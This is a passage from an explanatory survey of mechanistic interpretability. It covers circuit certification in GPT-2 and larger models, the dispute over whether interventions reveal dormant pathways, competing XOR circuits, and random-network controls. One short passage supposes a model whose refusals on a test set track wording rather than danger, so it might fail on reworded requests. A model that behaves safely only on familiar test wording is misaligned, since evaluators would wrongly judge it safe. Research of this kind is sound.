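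He and his colleagues compared the networks using integrated information, a quantity from a contested theory of consciousness. It measures roughly how much of a system's influence over its own past and future states would be lost under the least damaging way of cutting the system into parts. The recurrent network has 0.28 bits of integrated information. The chain has 0 because no unit feeds into its first unit, so cutting the connections into that unit removes no influence. The researchers chose this quantity as a test case because behaviour does not determine it, and their results do not depend on whether the theory is right.

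An experimenter who sees only inputs and outputs at this delay cannot show that the recurrent network's integrated information is above zero, however many trials she runs. If she records one interior unit, she needs the 17 or so trials mentioned earlier to reach odds of 20 to 1. If she records all four units, she needs only about four, even with a sensor that inverts a tenth of its readings. Comparing the outputs after one step or three would also reveal a difference. But He and colleagues prove that every recurrent network of this type has a feed-forward counterpart with the same outputs at any one delay the experimenter chooses.

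### Units that nobody records

Access to only part of a network can also leave its mechanism undetermined. If an experimenter sets the state of the recurrent network and records only three of its four units one step later, the fourth unit's reliability has no effect on her data. In a version of the network where the three recorded units are equally reliable, mechanisms with integrated information anywhere from 0 to 1.13 bits fit the data equally well.

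More trials cannot narrow this range. A 95% confidence interval must include the true value at least 95% of the time, whatever that value is. Since the systems with values of 0 and 1.13 bits produce identical data, the interval must contain both values at least 90% of the time. Its average width is therefore at least 0.9 × 1.13, or about 1.02 bits, while the largest possible value for any four-unit system is 1.21 bits.

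If two units are unrecorded, even long recordings of the others can fail to determine the mechanism. In work by He and colleagues, a unit's fidelity ranges from 0 (a coin toss) to 1 (perfect reliability). In a five-unit network, fidelities of 0.40 and 0.80 for the hidden units produce exactly the same recordings as 0.50 and 0.64, because only their product, 0.32, affects the other units. The weights into and out of a ReLU unit are ambiguous in a similar way. But here the ambiguity disappears if the experimenter sets one hidden unit directly, even once.

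Some claims can be hard to establish even with complete recordings. Integrated information is the total damage done by the cut that does the least damage per severed connection. If all four units are equally reliable, several cuts tie, and the largest total among them is used, which is 1.13 bits. If one unit is even slightly less reliable, the cut that isolates it does the least damage per connection, and the value drops to 0.33 bits.

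Near such a jump, a claim can be true by a wide margin and still be hard to certify. In one case, the true value exceeded the claimed minimum by about 0.39 bits, but the effort needed to certify the claim quadrupled each time the mechanism's distance from the jump halved. The researchers also drew 6,000 mechanisms at random and found that the same claim was true for about 87% of them. It held by at least 0.13 bits in each of those cases, yet the effort at the 99th percentile was 880 times the median.

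### Equal accuracy, different circuits

The size of a circuit can jump in the same way, because researchers find it by choosing the smallest set of parts that exceeds a threshold. He and colleagues studied 30 recurrent networks that all had perfect accuracy, but whose circuits contained two, three or four units at a 90% threshold. Each network had only six hidden units, so the researchers could test every possible set of units on every combination of inputs. In ten of the networks, the circuit size changed during training without a corresponding change in accuracy.

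They also tested six models with the architecture of GPT-2 small. One was OpenAI's original. The other five came from Stanford University and differed from one another only in the random seed used for training. The models had to complete sentences such as "After Ann and Tom left, Tom gave the keys to", where the answer is Ann, the name that appears only once. In the donor sentence, Ann's name is repeated instead, so the answer is Tom.

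Each model has 144 attention heads, which are components that carry information from earlier words to later ones. The researchers replaced the outputs of some heads at the last word with those from the donor sentence. The intervention succeeded if the model then preferred the donor's answer. The results, including the smallest number of heads that exceeded each threshold, were:

| Model | Accuracy | Success with best pair | Success with best three | Heads at 90% | Heads at 95% |
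|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI original | 99.6% | 46.6% | 90.5% | 3 | 4 |
| Seed 21 | 99.2% | 96.3% | 99.7% | 2 | 2 |
| Seed 49 | 98.9% | 90.7% | 99.2% | 2 | 3 |
| Seed 81 | 99.7% | 97.5% | 99.9% | 2 | 2 |
| Seed 343 | 99.5% | 90.5% | 99.0% | 2 | 3 |
| Seed 777 | 99.8% | 95.6% | 99.7% | 2 | 2 |

The researchers tested every pair among the 144 heads, but they tested larger sets only among the 14 heads with the largest individual effects. So the original's figure of 4 at the 95% threshold applies only within those 14.

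The original model seems to differ substantially from the others. Its best pair of heads works less than half the time, and its best three heads are in layers 7 and 8, counting from 0. The best pairs in the Stanford models have one head in layer 8 and the other in layer 9 or 10. The order of heads within a layer is arbitrary, but reordering them cannot move a head to another layer.

The differences among the Stanford models are less impressive. In four of the five, the best pair is a head in layer 8 and one in layer 10, and a few percentage points determine whether the count at the 95% threshold is two or three. In one model, that count went from two to three and back during the second half of training, while accuracy stayed above 97%. Circuit size can vary at equal accuracy, and a change in size does not necessarily mean that the network has adopted a different method.

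Small samples also make it easy to overstate what a circuit can do. The researchers simulated the common practice of testing candidate sets on a batch of prompts and reporting whether any exceeds the threshold. When the best set was actually half a percentage point below the threshold, this method wrongly reported success 38% of the time with 100 prompts and 16% with 2,000. There were no such errors with their certificates in 3,600 audits of the language models.

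### Predicting the cost of an audit

For larger models, nobody can tabulate every possible result in advance. He and colleagues therefore audited seven language models with between 0.36 and 7.6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers, mainly weights) on up to three tasks each: the name-completion task, recalling a country's capital, and answering multiple-choice questions.

For each model and task, they first searched for promising sets of heads and ran a pilot test. They then registered claims that at most k heads were sufficient at a given threshold, along with the candidate sets and the predicted cost. They began the live interventions only after registering the claims, and ran each one on a newly drawn pair of prompts.

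They certified 220 of the 223 audited claims, using between 32 and about 45,000 interventions per claim. The number of interventions fell within the predicted range 89% of the time, and every certified set also exceeded its threshold on a separate sample. The three claims they failed to certify all concerned models from one family, SmolLM2, and could still be true.

The number of interventions needed to certify a set of heads depended much more on how far the set's success rate was from the threshold than on the size of the model. For recalling capitals at a 90% threshold, certification took 100 interventions in the 3.1-billion-parameter model, where the set succeeded 98.3% of the time, and 14,093 in the 0.36-billion-parameter model, where the set succeeded 90.7% of the time.

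There can be as many as 10²⁶ possible sets of heads, but this number has little effect on how much evidence is needed to certify one. The certificate counts only evidence gathered after the search proposes a set, so a lucky result during the search cannot bias the outcome. It also gives the most weight to the sets proposed first, so a set early in the list takes little evidence to certify, however many other sets were never tried.

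### Why "no smaller set" costs more

An experimenter can show that some set of k heads is sufficient by finding one set that works, so the minimum work required depends only on the best set. To show that no smaller set is sufficient, she has to rule out every smaller set, and the minimum work is the sum of the work needed to rule out each one.

In the 3.1-billion-parameter model, it took 100 interventions to certify that three heads were enough for recalling capitals. Ruling out each of the 576 heads on its own took 1,152 interventions, and ruling out all 165,600 pairs took 331,456. That is only about two interventions per pair, because nearly every pair failed immediately, and a pair that succeeded 90% of the time would fail twice in a row only 1% of the time.

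Testing so many pairs does not require a stricter standard for each one. If the claim "no pair is sufficient" is false, at least one pair is sufficient. The experimenter can assert the claim only if she wrongly rules out that pair, which has probability at most α.

He and colleagues could establish the exact circuit size at the 90% threshold for six of the 16 combinations of model and task. For recalling capitals, the circuit had three heads in the Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 3.1 billion parameters but two in the 1.5-billion-parameter model, although all three models were at least 99.9% accurate. In the largest model, they could show only that the name-completion task required between two and seven heads.

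### Sufficient does not mean unique

A certificate that three heads are sufficient does not rule out other sufficient sets of three. In one recurrent network that He and colleagues examined partway through training, three sets of at most three units exceeded the 90% threshold, with success rates of 94.0%, 93.2% and 90.2%. An experimenter could correctly certify whichever of these sets they found first.

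The small language models provide better evidence of uniqueness. In each of the five Stanford models, only one of the 10,296 possible pairs of heads exceeded 90%. In OpenAI's original, only one set of three did, but the researchers tested only sets drawn from 14 of the 144 heads. Other groups have also found competing circuits for the same model, which is another reason for caution.

Certifying uniqueness would take many more interventions in a larger model. The 3.1-billion-parameter model has about 31.7 million possible sets of three heads. At two interventions per set, ruling out all but one would take about 63 million interventions, compared with the 100 that showed one set to be sufficient. Each set with a success rate just below the threshold would require thousands more.

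Even a unique set of heads is not a complete mechanism. In the name-completion test, the circuit is faithful in the sense that replacing its outputs at the last word usually switches the model's preference between two names. This shows where the model carries information about which name was repeated, but not how earlier layers computed it or what calculation each head performs. Those are separate claims, and even an experimenter with full access to the weights would have to specify what would count against each one before testing it.

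## The view that one true explanation is not needed

An experimenter who has found three attention heads sufficient for a task may not care whether three others would also work if she only wants to switch the model's answer. Pragmatists about explanation take this attitude more generally. They judge an explanation by what it lets someone predict and change, so they can accept several explanations of one network at once.

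Méloux and colleagues, in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, discuss pragmatism as a possible response to finding many explanations for the same network. They cite Bas van Fraassen, who held that an explanation answers a "why" question and that the context determines what makes a good answer. James Woodward's account of causal explanation adds the more definite requirement that an explanation let us work out what would happen if things were different. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, cite Woodward for the point that if we know which parts produce a phenomenon, we know how to change it.

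### Magnetic poles as a working tool

Engineers still calculate with magnetic poles, although the hydrogen measurements rule out literal ones. Suppose an engineer lines up two of the neodymium bars from the earlier example, each 5 cm long with poles of ±100 ampere-metres. The north end of one faces the south end of the other across a gap of 10 cm. Treating the poles as points, she multiplies the strengths of each pair, divides by the square of the distance between them, and multiplies by μ0/4π, which is 10⁻⁷. One pair is 10 cm apart, two are 15 cm apart and one is 20 cm apart, so the attraction is

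F = 10⁻⁷ × 100² × (1/0.10² − 2/0.15² + 1/0.20²) ≈ 0.036 newtons

or about the weight of 3.7 grams. To get this from the current model, she would have to add up the forces between two sheets of current, each carrying 50,000 amperes.

She can also use the pole calculation to predict what will happen if she changes the arrangement. Turning one bar round reverses the force, and widening the gap to 20 cm cuts it to about a ninth. By the pragmatic standard, the pole calculation is a good explanation of the force, and so is the longer one based on currents.

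The engineer's explanation would be worse if she took the poles literally. Sawing a bar magnet in half gives two pieces, each with a north and a south pole. She predicts this correctly because she calculates the charge from the magnetisation at every surface, including the two new ones. If she pictured the charges as objects fixed at the ends of the bar, she would expect one piece to have only a north pole and the other only a south pole.

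### Explanations at different levels

Pluralists accept more than one explanation for a separate reason. They can insist that explanations be true, because two true explanations may describe the same thing in different amounts of detail. Williams and colleagues give the example of a brain cell. In an account of a brain circuit, the cell's firing is a single step, but the firing can itself be explained by the opening and closing of ion channels. Neither account is more real than the other. Similarly, "it adds the two excesses" and a full list of weights are both correct descriptions of network A.

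Williams and colleagues therefore object to the search for what they call the "One True Decomposition" of a network. Their main example is sparse autoencoders, separate networks trained to rewrite a layer's activations as a combination of a few "features" from a long list. When researchers allow a longer list, some features split, so a punctuation feature might become one for commas and another for full stops. Researchers often see this as a sign that they have not yet found the true list. Williams and colleagues reply that there may be no true list, and that the best level of detail depends on whether the aim is to control outputs, understand how a model generalises or detect deception.

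Explanations can still conflict under pluralism. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as conflicting when they share a goal and simplify the network in the same way, but make different claims about its internals. "It sorts the list" is compatible with a description of which units make each comparison, because the description only adds detail. It conflicts with "it checks for duplicates by counting" if both are supposed to name the algorithm behind the same answers. Poisson and Ampère disagreed in this sense, because they made different claims about what a magnet contains. An engineer who uses poles only to calculate forces makes no such claim, so her use of them does not conflict with Ampère's model of electric currents.

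### The dispute over dormant pathways

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) argued in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that an explanation can give someone control over a network and still misdescribe it. They examined a version of the interchange intervention that replaces one combination of activations, such as the sum of two units, and leaves other combinations unchanged. Distributed alignment search finds the combination by training, usually by searching for the one that best switches the model's answer.

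Their smallest example is a network with three hidden units. For an input x, the activations are h1 = x, h2 = 0 and h3 = x, and the output is 2h2 + h3, so the network returns its input. h1 varies with the input but has no connection to the output. h2 is connected to the output but is always zero. It forms a dormant pathway, a route that ordinary inputs don't activate but that would change the output if something did.

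With an input of 1 and a donor input of 5, the possible interventions give these results:

| Value taken from the donor | h1 | h2 | h3 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| h1 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| h2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| h3 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| h1 + h2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

In the last row, the experimenter raises the sum h1 + h2 from 1 to the donor's 5 but keeps the difference h1 − h2 at 1, so h1 must be 3 and h2 must be 2. This intervention uses variation in a disconnected unit to activate a dormant one, and it produces the same output as replacing h3. From the output alone, she might conclude that the network carries its input to the output through h1 and h2.

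Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2 small on the name-completion task. They trained one combination of activations in the layer-8 MLP (a block of hidden units separate from the attention heads) and another in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. They measured the percentage by which each intervention reduced the model's log-odds preference for the correct name. A reduction above 100% means that the model prefers the wrong name on average.

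| What the researchers replaced | Layer-8 MLP | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The trained combination | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| All the activations at that point | −8% | 123.6% |

For the residual stream, "disconnected" means disconnected from the three attention heads that contribute most to copying the name. Removing the disconnected part hardly changes the residual stream result, whereas the MLP result depends heavily on a part that cannot affect the output by itself. The researchers could find an effective combination even after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers.

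They call the MLP result an illusion because the intervention creates a variable instead of finding one that the model already uses. They admit it is hard to say what the "true" explanation would be. The MLP might contain two real signals that normally cancel, and the intervention might have separated them. They think this is unlikely, partly because, by their argument, such combinations should exist in every MLP between two components that pass information along the residual stream. It would be surprising if all those MLPs took part in the task.

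In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the label "illusion" and regard these effects as discoveries about how networks represent information. Several of them had developed distributed alignment search. Wu and colleagues also argue that the test for an illusion rules out good explanations. In the three-unit network, raising h3 by 2 and lowering h2 by 1 leaves the output unchanged, so even the h3 direction has a part that doesn't affect the output. When they remove that part, the intervention raises the output only from 1 to 1.8, though everyone agrees that h3 carries the signal.

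That figure depends on a choice of scale. Makelov and colleagues define the intervention for a direction of length 1. If we rescale what remains of h3 to that length, the output is 5 again. The same happens with h1 + h2, so the test still doesn't distinguish the two in this network. The evidence from GPT-2 is stronger because the disconnected part made a large difference in one place and a small one in the other.

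Wu and colleagues raise a different objection about GPT-2, that the MLP intervention changed the model's answer only 4.2% of the time. They interpret this as a failure to find any relevant structure. They point out that log-odds can fall by a large fraction without the answer changing. If the probability of the correct name drops from 0.505 to 0.5025, the model's preference for it halves but the answer is the same. Makelov and colleagues defend their measure by arguing that several components often contribute to one signal, so three components with effects of this size could together change the answer.

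Both sides think the layer-8 MLP contributes little to the task, and both found the relevant information in the residual stream. They disagree about what a successful intervention establishes. Wu and colleagues consider an explanation faithful under the interventions performed if it correctly predicts the result of every one. Makelov and colleagues also want it to describe the route the model uses when nobody intervenes.

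Wu and colleagues accept that their standard can allow more than one explanation. The three-unit network copies its input through h3, but if we treat h1 + h2 and h1 − h2 as its units, it computes x − x + x. Both descriptions are correct, and further interventions show how they differ. Replacing h2 with its donor value leaves the output at 1, whereas replacing h1 − h2 changes it to −3. They expect that sufficiently complex networks will still have several fully correct descriptions.

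Later writers have drawn different lessons from the exchange. Méloux and colleagues think stating the goal resolves it, because the explanations that Wu and colleagues defend still allow prediction and control. Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite Makelov and colleagues' paper as evidence that plausible explanations can mislead. Stating the goal does settle one case. Makelov and colleagues also found that edits that make a model recall a different fact, such as placing the Eiffel Tower in Rome, can work through a dormant pathway. They see nothing wrong with that if the aim is to change the fact, but it is a mistake to infer from a successful edit that the model had stored the fact in the edited layer.

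### Criteria for preferring one explanation

Researchers who do want to choose between conflicting explanations need some basis for the choice. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, describe a case in which two teams analysed the same model and reached explanations that both seemed valid but were inconsistent. They propose a list of "explanatory virtues" drawn from the philosophy of science, and give most weight to three:

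- Simplicity, which can mean positing few entities, having a short description or being the output of a short program.
- Fruitfulness, or how well the explanation predicts data that its authors did not have when they devised it.
- Being hard to vary, which means that no small edit improves the balance between accuracy and complexity. In symbols, the explanation is at a local maximum of log P(data | explanation) − complexity.

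They also value unification, the ability to connect separate observations. Suppose an explanation gives each of two observations a probability of ½ but implies that they always occur together. The probability of both is then ½, instead of the ¼ we would get by multiplying their probabilities. The logarithm of the ratio between ½ and ¼, here one bit, measures what the explanation adds by connecting the observations. Ayonrinde and Jaburi find that circuit research does poorly on this criterion, because researchers usually explain one task at a time and pay little attention to how circuits share parts.

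Different measures of simplicity can favour different explanations. Sparse autoencoders traditionally favour explanations with few active features, so the researcher has to choose the length of the feature list. Ayonrinde and Jaburi report that minimising the length of the whole description instead avoids unwanted feature splitting and gives a principled way to choose the list's length. A poor measure of simplicity may therefore partly cause the problem that Williams and colleagues attribute to a mistaken search for one true list. However, simplicity did not single out one explanation in Méloux and colleagues' experiments.

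Pragmatists can use these criteria too, but Ayonrinde and Jaburi value them as signs of truth. In their companion paper on the philosophy of interpretability, they argue that it would be a miracle if an explanation kept making successful new predictions about a network's internals without being at least roughly true. The pole model shows why this argument shouldn't be applied too widely. It predicts the field everywhere outside a magnet, and the equivalence proof explains this success without assuming that poles exist. But Ayonrinde and Jaburi want an explanation to predict the activations at each layer, including under interventions, which is more like measuring the field inside the magnet.

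### Cases that nobody has tested

The main objection to pragmatism is that two explanations can make the same predictions for every tested case and different predictions for the next one. Suppose a language model refuses every dangerous request in a test set. One researcher thinks it recognises dangerous subjects, and another thinks it recognises wording that happens to be common in the test set. Both explanations predict all of these refusals, but only the first predicts that the model will refuse a dangerous request in unusual wording. Anyone who claims that the model will stay safe needs to know which explanation is right.

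A pragmatist can reply that this is a failure of prediction, so the wrong explanation is worse by the pragmatic standard too. Researchers should say which cases an explanation is meant to cover, then look for inputs on which competing explanations make different predictions. In this example, they could reword the requests. Williams and colleagues recommend careful behavioural studies of edge cases and breakdowns because these can reveal signs of a particular algorithm.

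This reply works only if somebody has thought of the rival explanation and can find an input that distinguishes the two. The engineer is in a better position because the equivalence proof covers every point outside the magnet, including those where nobody has measured the field. Most explanations of networks have no such proof. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that the best explanation depends partly on what someone wants to do with it, and that a rough one may be enough to monitor or steer a model. A guarantee about the behaviour of a safety-critical system may need much more detail.

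A method called compact proofs can provide a guarantee by using an explanation of a network to prove that the network's accuracy on a specified range of inputs is at least a certain figure. Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider it promising because it takes account of many of their explanatory virtues. Running the network on every input also gives such a guarantee, but a good explanation makes the proof much shorter, while a poor one gives a weak guarantee or none. Researchers do not yet know how to get informative guarantees this way for much larger models, and a proof covers only the inputs in its specified range.

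## How many explanations survive testing in small networks

In a large network, nobody can list every possible explanation, so a researcher whose explanation passes a test does not know how many others would pass it too. In a network with a handful of units, she can check them all. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux and colleagues trained small networks on logic functions such as XOR and counted every explanation that met the usual standards.

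### Two ways to search

Some researchers look for a circuit first and interpret it afterwards. To test a candidate circuit, they remove the rest of the network and check whether the circuit alone gives the same outputs. They then assign a logic gate to each unit, so that the gates' true and false values fit the units' activations.

One unit can fit several logic gates. Suppose a unit's activations on the inputs 00, 01, 10 and 11 are 0, 1, 1 and 2. The unit computes "A or B" if any activation above ½ counts as true, but "A and B" if only activations above 1½ count.

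Other researchers start with an algorithm and look for the parts of the network that carry it out. They match each intermediate value of the algorithm to some part of the network and test the match with interchange interventions, which replace the value in both with the one computed from a different input. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of these swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same answer.

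This test can reject a wrong algorithm. For example, a network can compute XOR with two hidden units,

h1 = max(0, a + b)

h2 = max(0, a + b − 1)

and the output h1 − 2h2, where anything above ½ counts as true. Match h1 to "A or B" and h2 to "A and B". The network then agrees with Formula 1 from the earlier section, "(A or B) and not (A and B)", after every possible swap. With 01 as the input and 11 as the donor, for instance, replacing "A and B" makes the formula false. In the network, the same swap changes the output from 1 to −1, which also counts as false.

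Formula 2, "(A and not B) or (not A and B)", fails. When the input is 01 and the donor is 10, replacing the value of "not A and B" with its value from the donor makes the formula false. But h1 and h2 have the same activations for both inputs, so swapping those activations cannot change the network's output.

### Tens of thousands of explanations for XOR

Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits in their XOR network that reproduced its behaviour perfectly. On average, 535.8 interpretations fitted each circuit's activations, making about 45,500 explanations in total. They also started from two candidate algorithms and found 159 ways to match them to the network with perfect interchange intervention accuracy.

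As the width of the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the algorithm-first search. Training one network on several logic functions at once tended to reduce this number, but seldom to one. The problem also extended beyond logic functions, as the last layers of a network that classified handwritten digits contained 3,209 valid circuits.

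These figures leave out a lot. XOR has many formulas besides the two the researchers tried. They matched intermediate values only to sets of whole units, so they did not count mixtures such as the sum h1 + h2 in the dispute over dormant pathways. They also did not count nearly perfect circuits or search the earlier layers of the digit classifier.

In another way, the figures overstate the disagreement, because they count a circuit with a harmless extra connection as a separate circuit. A follow-up study, *Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis*, found that networks trained on simpler tasks settled on a single causal pathway but had more redundant circuits. A long list of circuits can therefore describe the same pathway repeatedly. Differences between interpretations are harder to dismiss, because "A or B" and "A and B" are different claims about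 what a unit does.

The number of explanations that survive also depends on the kind of part they are built from. An attention head is much larger than a single connection, so there are fewer ways to vary a circuit made of heads. This may help explain why only one pair of heads passed the interchange test in each of the Stanford models.

### Why the smallest circuit does not win

An obvious way to choose among working circuits is to prefer the smallest. In the XOR experiments this left many incompatible circuits tied. Méloux and several colleagues later explained how such ties arise in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), using a network with one input, X, which is 0 or 1. Two units, A and B, each copy X, and the output is "A or B". To test a circuit, the experimenter sets any unit outside it to 0. The circuits then predict these outputs:

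| | X = 1, no intervention | X = 0, A set to 1 | X = 0, B set to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full network | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Circuit with A only | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Circuit with B only | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Circuit with both | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Without interventions, all three circuits match the network on both values of X. A preference for small circuits eliminates the one that contains both units, the only one that correctly predicts the results of the interventions, and leaves A and B tied. Since the two units are interchangeable, no rule that treats them alike can break the tie.

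Philosophers call this overdetermination, meaning that each of several causes would have produced the effect on its own. Setting single units by hand removes the ambiguity here, but only because we know where the two pathways are. In a larger network, a backup pathway may be active only on some inputs, and researchers do not know in advance which interventions would reveal it.

In the follow-up study, training networks to be sparse, through penalties on the size of the weights and similar methods, was only weakly associated with having a unique circuit. Wider layers led to significantly more equivalent circuits.

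### Two subcircuits under stronger tests

In 2026 a researcher writing as "unruly abstractions" published "Which Circuit is it?", a series of posts about choosing between the circuits of one small network. The network computed XOR with two hidden layers of two units each, and was trained on inputs that included some random noise. Several of its subcircuits gave the right answer on all four inputs. Some had the same number of connections in different places, so counting connections could not single one out. The researcher numbered the subcircuits by which units they kept and focused on two of the best, 34 and 44. At this stage each subcircuit kept as many connections as possible.

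The first two tests compared only outputs, and neither clearly favoured one subcircuit. In one, adding noise to the inputs made every subcircuit begin to disagree with the full network. Subcircuit 34 agreed with the network slightly more often than 44 did, but for one input 44 seemed to follow the network's raw output more closely. The other test used unusual inputs, such as 0 and 10 in place of 0 and 1, where the answer should still be "true".

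In a second network, trained with almost no noise, output tests distinguished the subcircuits but ranked them differently. Subcircuit 44 did better than subcircuit 47 under noise but worse on unusual inputs. Some subcircuits gave the right answer under noise more often than the full network did. Training with so little noise had constrained the network at only four points, and its behaviour elsewhere was largely due to chance in training.

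The author then returned to the first network and set the activations of individual units. If a subcircuit explains the behaviour, changing a unit inside it should affect the subcircuit and the full network alike. Changing a unit outside it should make no difference to the full network. The author used both normal activations and extreme ones:

| Unit that the author changed | Normal activations | Extreme activations |
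|---|---|---|
| Inside the subcircuit | 34 slightly closer to the network than 44 | Most subcircuits passed |
| Outside the subcircuit | 34 and 44 both passed | All subcircuits failed |

The extreme activations inside the circuit were probably uninformative because these units apply tanh, which is almost flat far from zero. A large change therefore has much the same effect in every subcircuit. Averaged over all four conditions, 34 came out ahead, but the author did not think the gap was big enough to decide the question. The failures in the last column show that units outside a circuit can affect the output. It is less clear how much this matters when the network runs normally, since the activations that caused the failures never occur then.

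In the fourth post, *Comparing Across Possible Worlds*, the author swapped whole subcircuits between runs. The network processes two inputs, and the experimenter moves the subcircuit's activations from one run into the other, or moves everything else and leaves the subcircuit alone. There are four scores:

- Sufficiency is high if the subcircuit's activations carry the original answer into the other run.
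- Necessity is high if the original answer disappears when the subcircuit's activations are replaced.
- Completeness is high if the rest of the network cannot carry the original answer into the other run by itself.
- Independence is high if the original answer survives when the rest of the network is replaced.

Several subcircuits had perfect scores for sufficiency and necessity, but only subcircuit 34 had the highest scores for completeness and independence. The units left out of a circuit therefore distinguished the candidates better than the units in it.

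Even then, 34 was not a single explanation. Its units can be connected in several ways that give the right answers, and these variants all had the same scores. Some were not just smaller versions of others, so the tied variants had real differences in wiring. The author suspects that tests on activations cannot narrow the explanations further and plans to study the weights directly.

This is one pair of subcircuits in one network with four standard inputs, and the lead under interventions depended on giving four rather different tests equal weight. Still, each stronger test removed some of the ambiguity, and the exhaustive search showed what remained.

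### When the map does the computing

To compare an algorithm with a network, a researcher needs a map from the network's activations to the algorithm's intermediate values. The simplest map picks out individual units. A linear map can also use weighted sums of units, as distributed alignment search does. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) asked what happens if the map can be arbitrarily complicated, as long as it is reversible. The researcher uses the map to translate a layer's activations into new coordinates, swaps some of those coordinates, and translates the result back.

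They proved that any algorithm that solves a task then fits any network that solves the same task. "Fits" here means that the two agree after every interchange intervention, including combinations of several swaps. The theorem has four further conditions:

- The possible inputs can be numbered in a list, as texts can.
- No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer.
- In every layer, each possible output has some activations that would lead to it.
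- The network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.

The XOR formulas illustrate how the proof works. Suppose a hidden layer has different activations for each of the four inputs, and we want to match it to Formula 1. We build a map that identifies the input from the activations, computes "A or B" and "A and B", and writes each result to its own coordinate. A spare coordinate records the input.

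We take 01 as the input and replace "A and B" with its value for 11. The coordinates then contain true for "A or B", true for "A and B", and a record that the input was 01. No real input produces this combination, so we can define the map to translate it back into any activations we like. We choose activations that make the network output "false", as Formula 1 requires. The same method works for Formula 2, because the map performs the computation that we wanted to attribute to the network.

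The theorem does not apply to the two-unit XOR network from the start of this section. That network has the same hidden activations for 01 and 10, so no map, however complicated, can make it fit Formula 2. We can therefore rule out some algorithms when a network discards information. But Sutter and colleagues also proved that, ignoring rounding, transformers with random initial weights almost surely keep all the information about their input, so such exceptions may be rare in language models.

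A theorem about which maps exist does not show whether anyone could find them, so the researchers trained maps on a task with four short lists of numbers. The network had to determine whether the first two lists matched and whether the last two did, then report whether those two answers were the same. One candidate algorithm made both comparisons separately before combining the results.

How well this algorithm fitted each layer of a trained network depended on the type of map used. With linear maps, it fitted the first layers much better than the third, which could easily lead a researcher to conclude that the network makes the comparisons early and then combines them. With a non-linear map, itself a small neural network, the fit was nearly perfect in all three layers. The most complex maps reached more than 80% accuracy even in the first layer of a network with random weights.

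One algorithm that only stored the first list was hard to fit, and stayed at around 50% with every kind of map. Further experiments suggested that the non-linear map was too small for this algorithm, because the network did seem to retain the list.

Sutter and colleagues also used the name-completion task from the earlier section on the Pythia family of language models. Their algorithm had one intermediate value, which recorded whether the sentence repeated the first name or the second. With a non-linear map, the algorithm fitted models with random weights perfectly, although those models could not do the task. In a model with 410 million parameters, the most complex map scored close to 100% throughout training, even though the model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps. The linear map's score rose roughly in line with the model's ability.

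This leaves researchers with what the paper calls the non-linear representation dilemma. If they allow only linear maps, they may miss information that a network stores non-linearly, and there is evidence that networks sometimes do this. But they learn almost nothing about the network from a perfect score if they allow any map.

### Testing networks that have nothing to find

In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. The analysis made many comparisons without correcting for their number, so some looked significant by chance.

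*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies the lesson to neural networks. Its main safeguard is to run the same analysis on networks with the same architecture but random weights. If there are B such networks, the p-value for the original result is

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

Twenty random networks are enough for p to fall below the usual threshold of 0.05, since the smallest possible p is then 1/21, or about 0.048. If the trained network and all twenty random ones score 100%, as could easily happen with the non-linear maps above, p is 21/21, or 1. The trained network's perfect score is then no evidence that it uses the algorithm.

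Méloux and his co-authors tried this on probes, which are simple classifiers trained to predict something from a network's activations. Their probes were trained to predict whether film reviews were positive or negative from the activations of BERT, Google's language model. At every layer the probes did better than chance, but not significantly better than probes trained on 100 randomised copies of the model. Random layers can pass on information already present in the words, so beating chance does not show that the trained layers computed anything.

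Besides using a completely random network as a comparison, researchers can randomise one part of the network, use a copy from partway through training, or shuffle the labels. Each comparison rules out a different alternative, so the paper recommends reporting which one was used. It also recommends that researchers state what questions an explanation is supposed to answer, what forms it may take and how they measure its errors. If several explanations tie, researchers should report all of them instead of whichever one their method happened to find.

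These controls detect explanations that would have appeared whatever the network had learned, but they do not distinguish between explanations that fit a trained network equally well. All 85 XOR circuits had the same perfect score, so comparing that score with scores from random networks would give them all the same p-value.

### Which restrictions narrow the choice

The *Dead Salmons* paper points out that when at least one explanation answers every question correctly, adding interventions can only shrink the set of perfect explanations. Allowing more kinds of explanation can only enlarge it. Sutter and colleagues' theorem describes an extreme case in which the map is so flexible that testing every possible interchange intervention would not rule out any algorithm that gives the right outputs. Only restrictions on the map can then rule one out.

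Restricting the map to individual units is strict, but it does not always rule out all but one explanation. Méloux and colleagues found their 159 matches under this restriction. It is also hard to justify when a network spreads information over many units. Linear maps are a natural compromise because each unit starts by taking a weighted sum of the activations it receives, so a linear map picks out information that a later unit could compute in one step. A complicated map may extract information that the network never uses in that form.

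This argument makes linear maps a reasonable choice, but it does not prove that a given network stores a given value linearly. Sutter and colleagues recommend linear maps when there is independent reason to think it does. Their training experiment seems to favour linear maps, since the linear map's score improved as the model learned the task, but they say they cannot formalise this intuition. The linear map also sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so it may have learned part of the task itself.

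Without a reason to assume linearity, researchers have to weigh a map's accuracy against its complexity. Researchers who used probes debated the same trade-off years earlier. They proposed several ways to penalise a complicated probe but never agreed on how much complexity a given gain in accuracy was worth.

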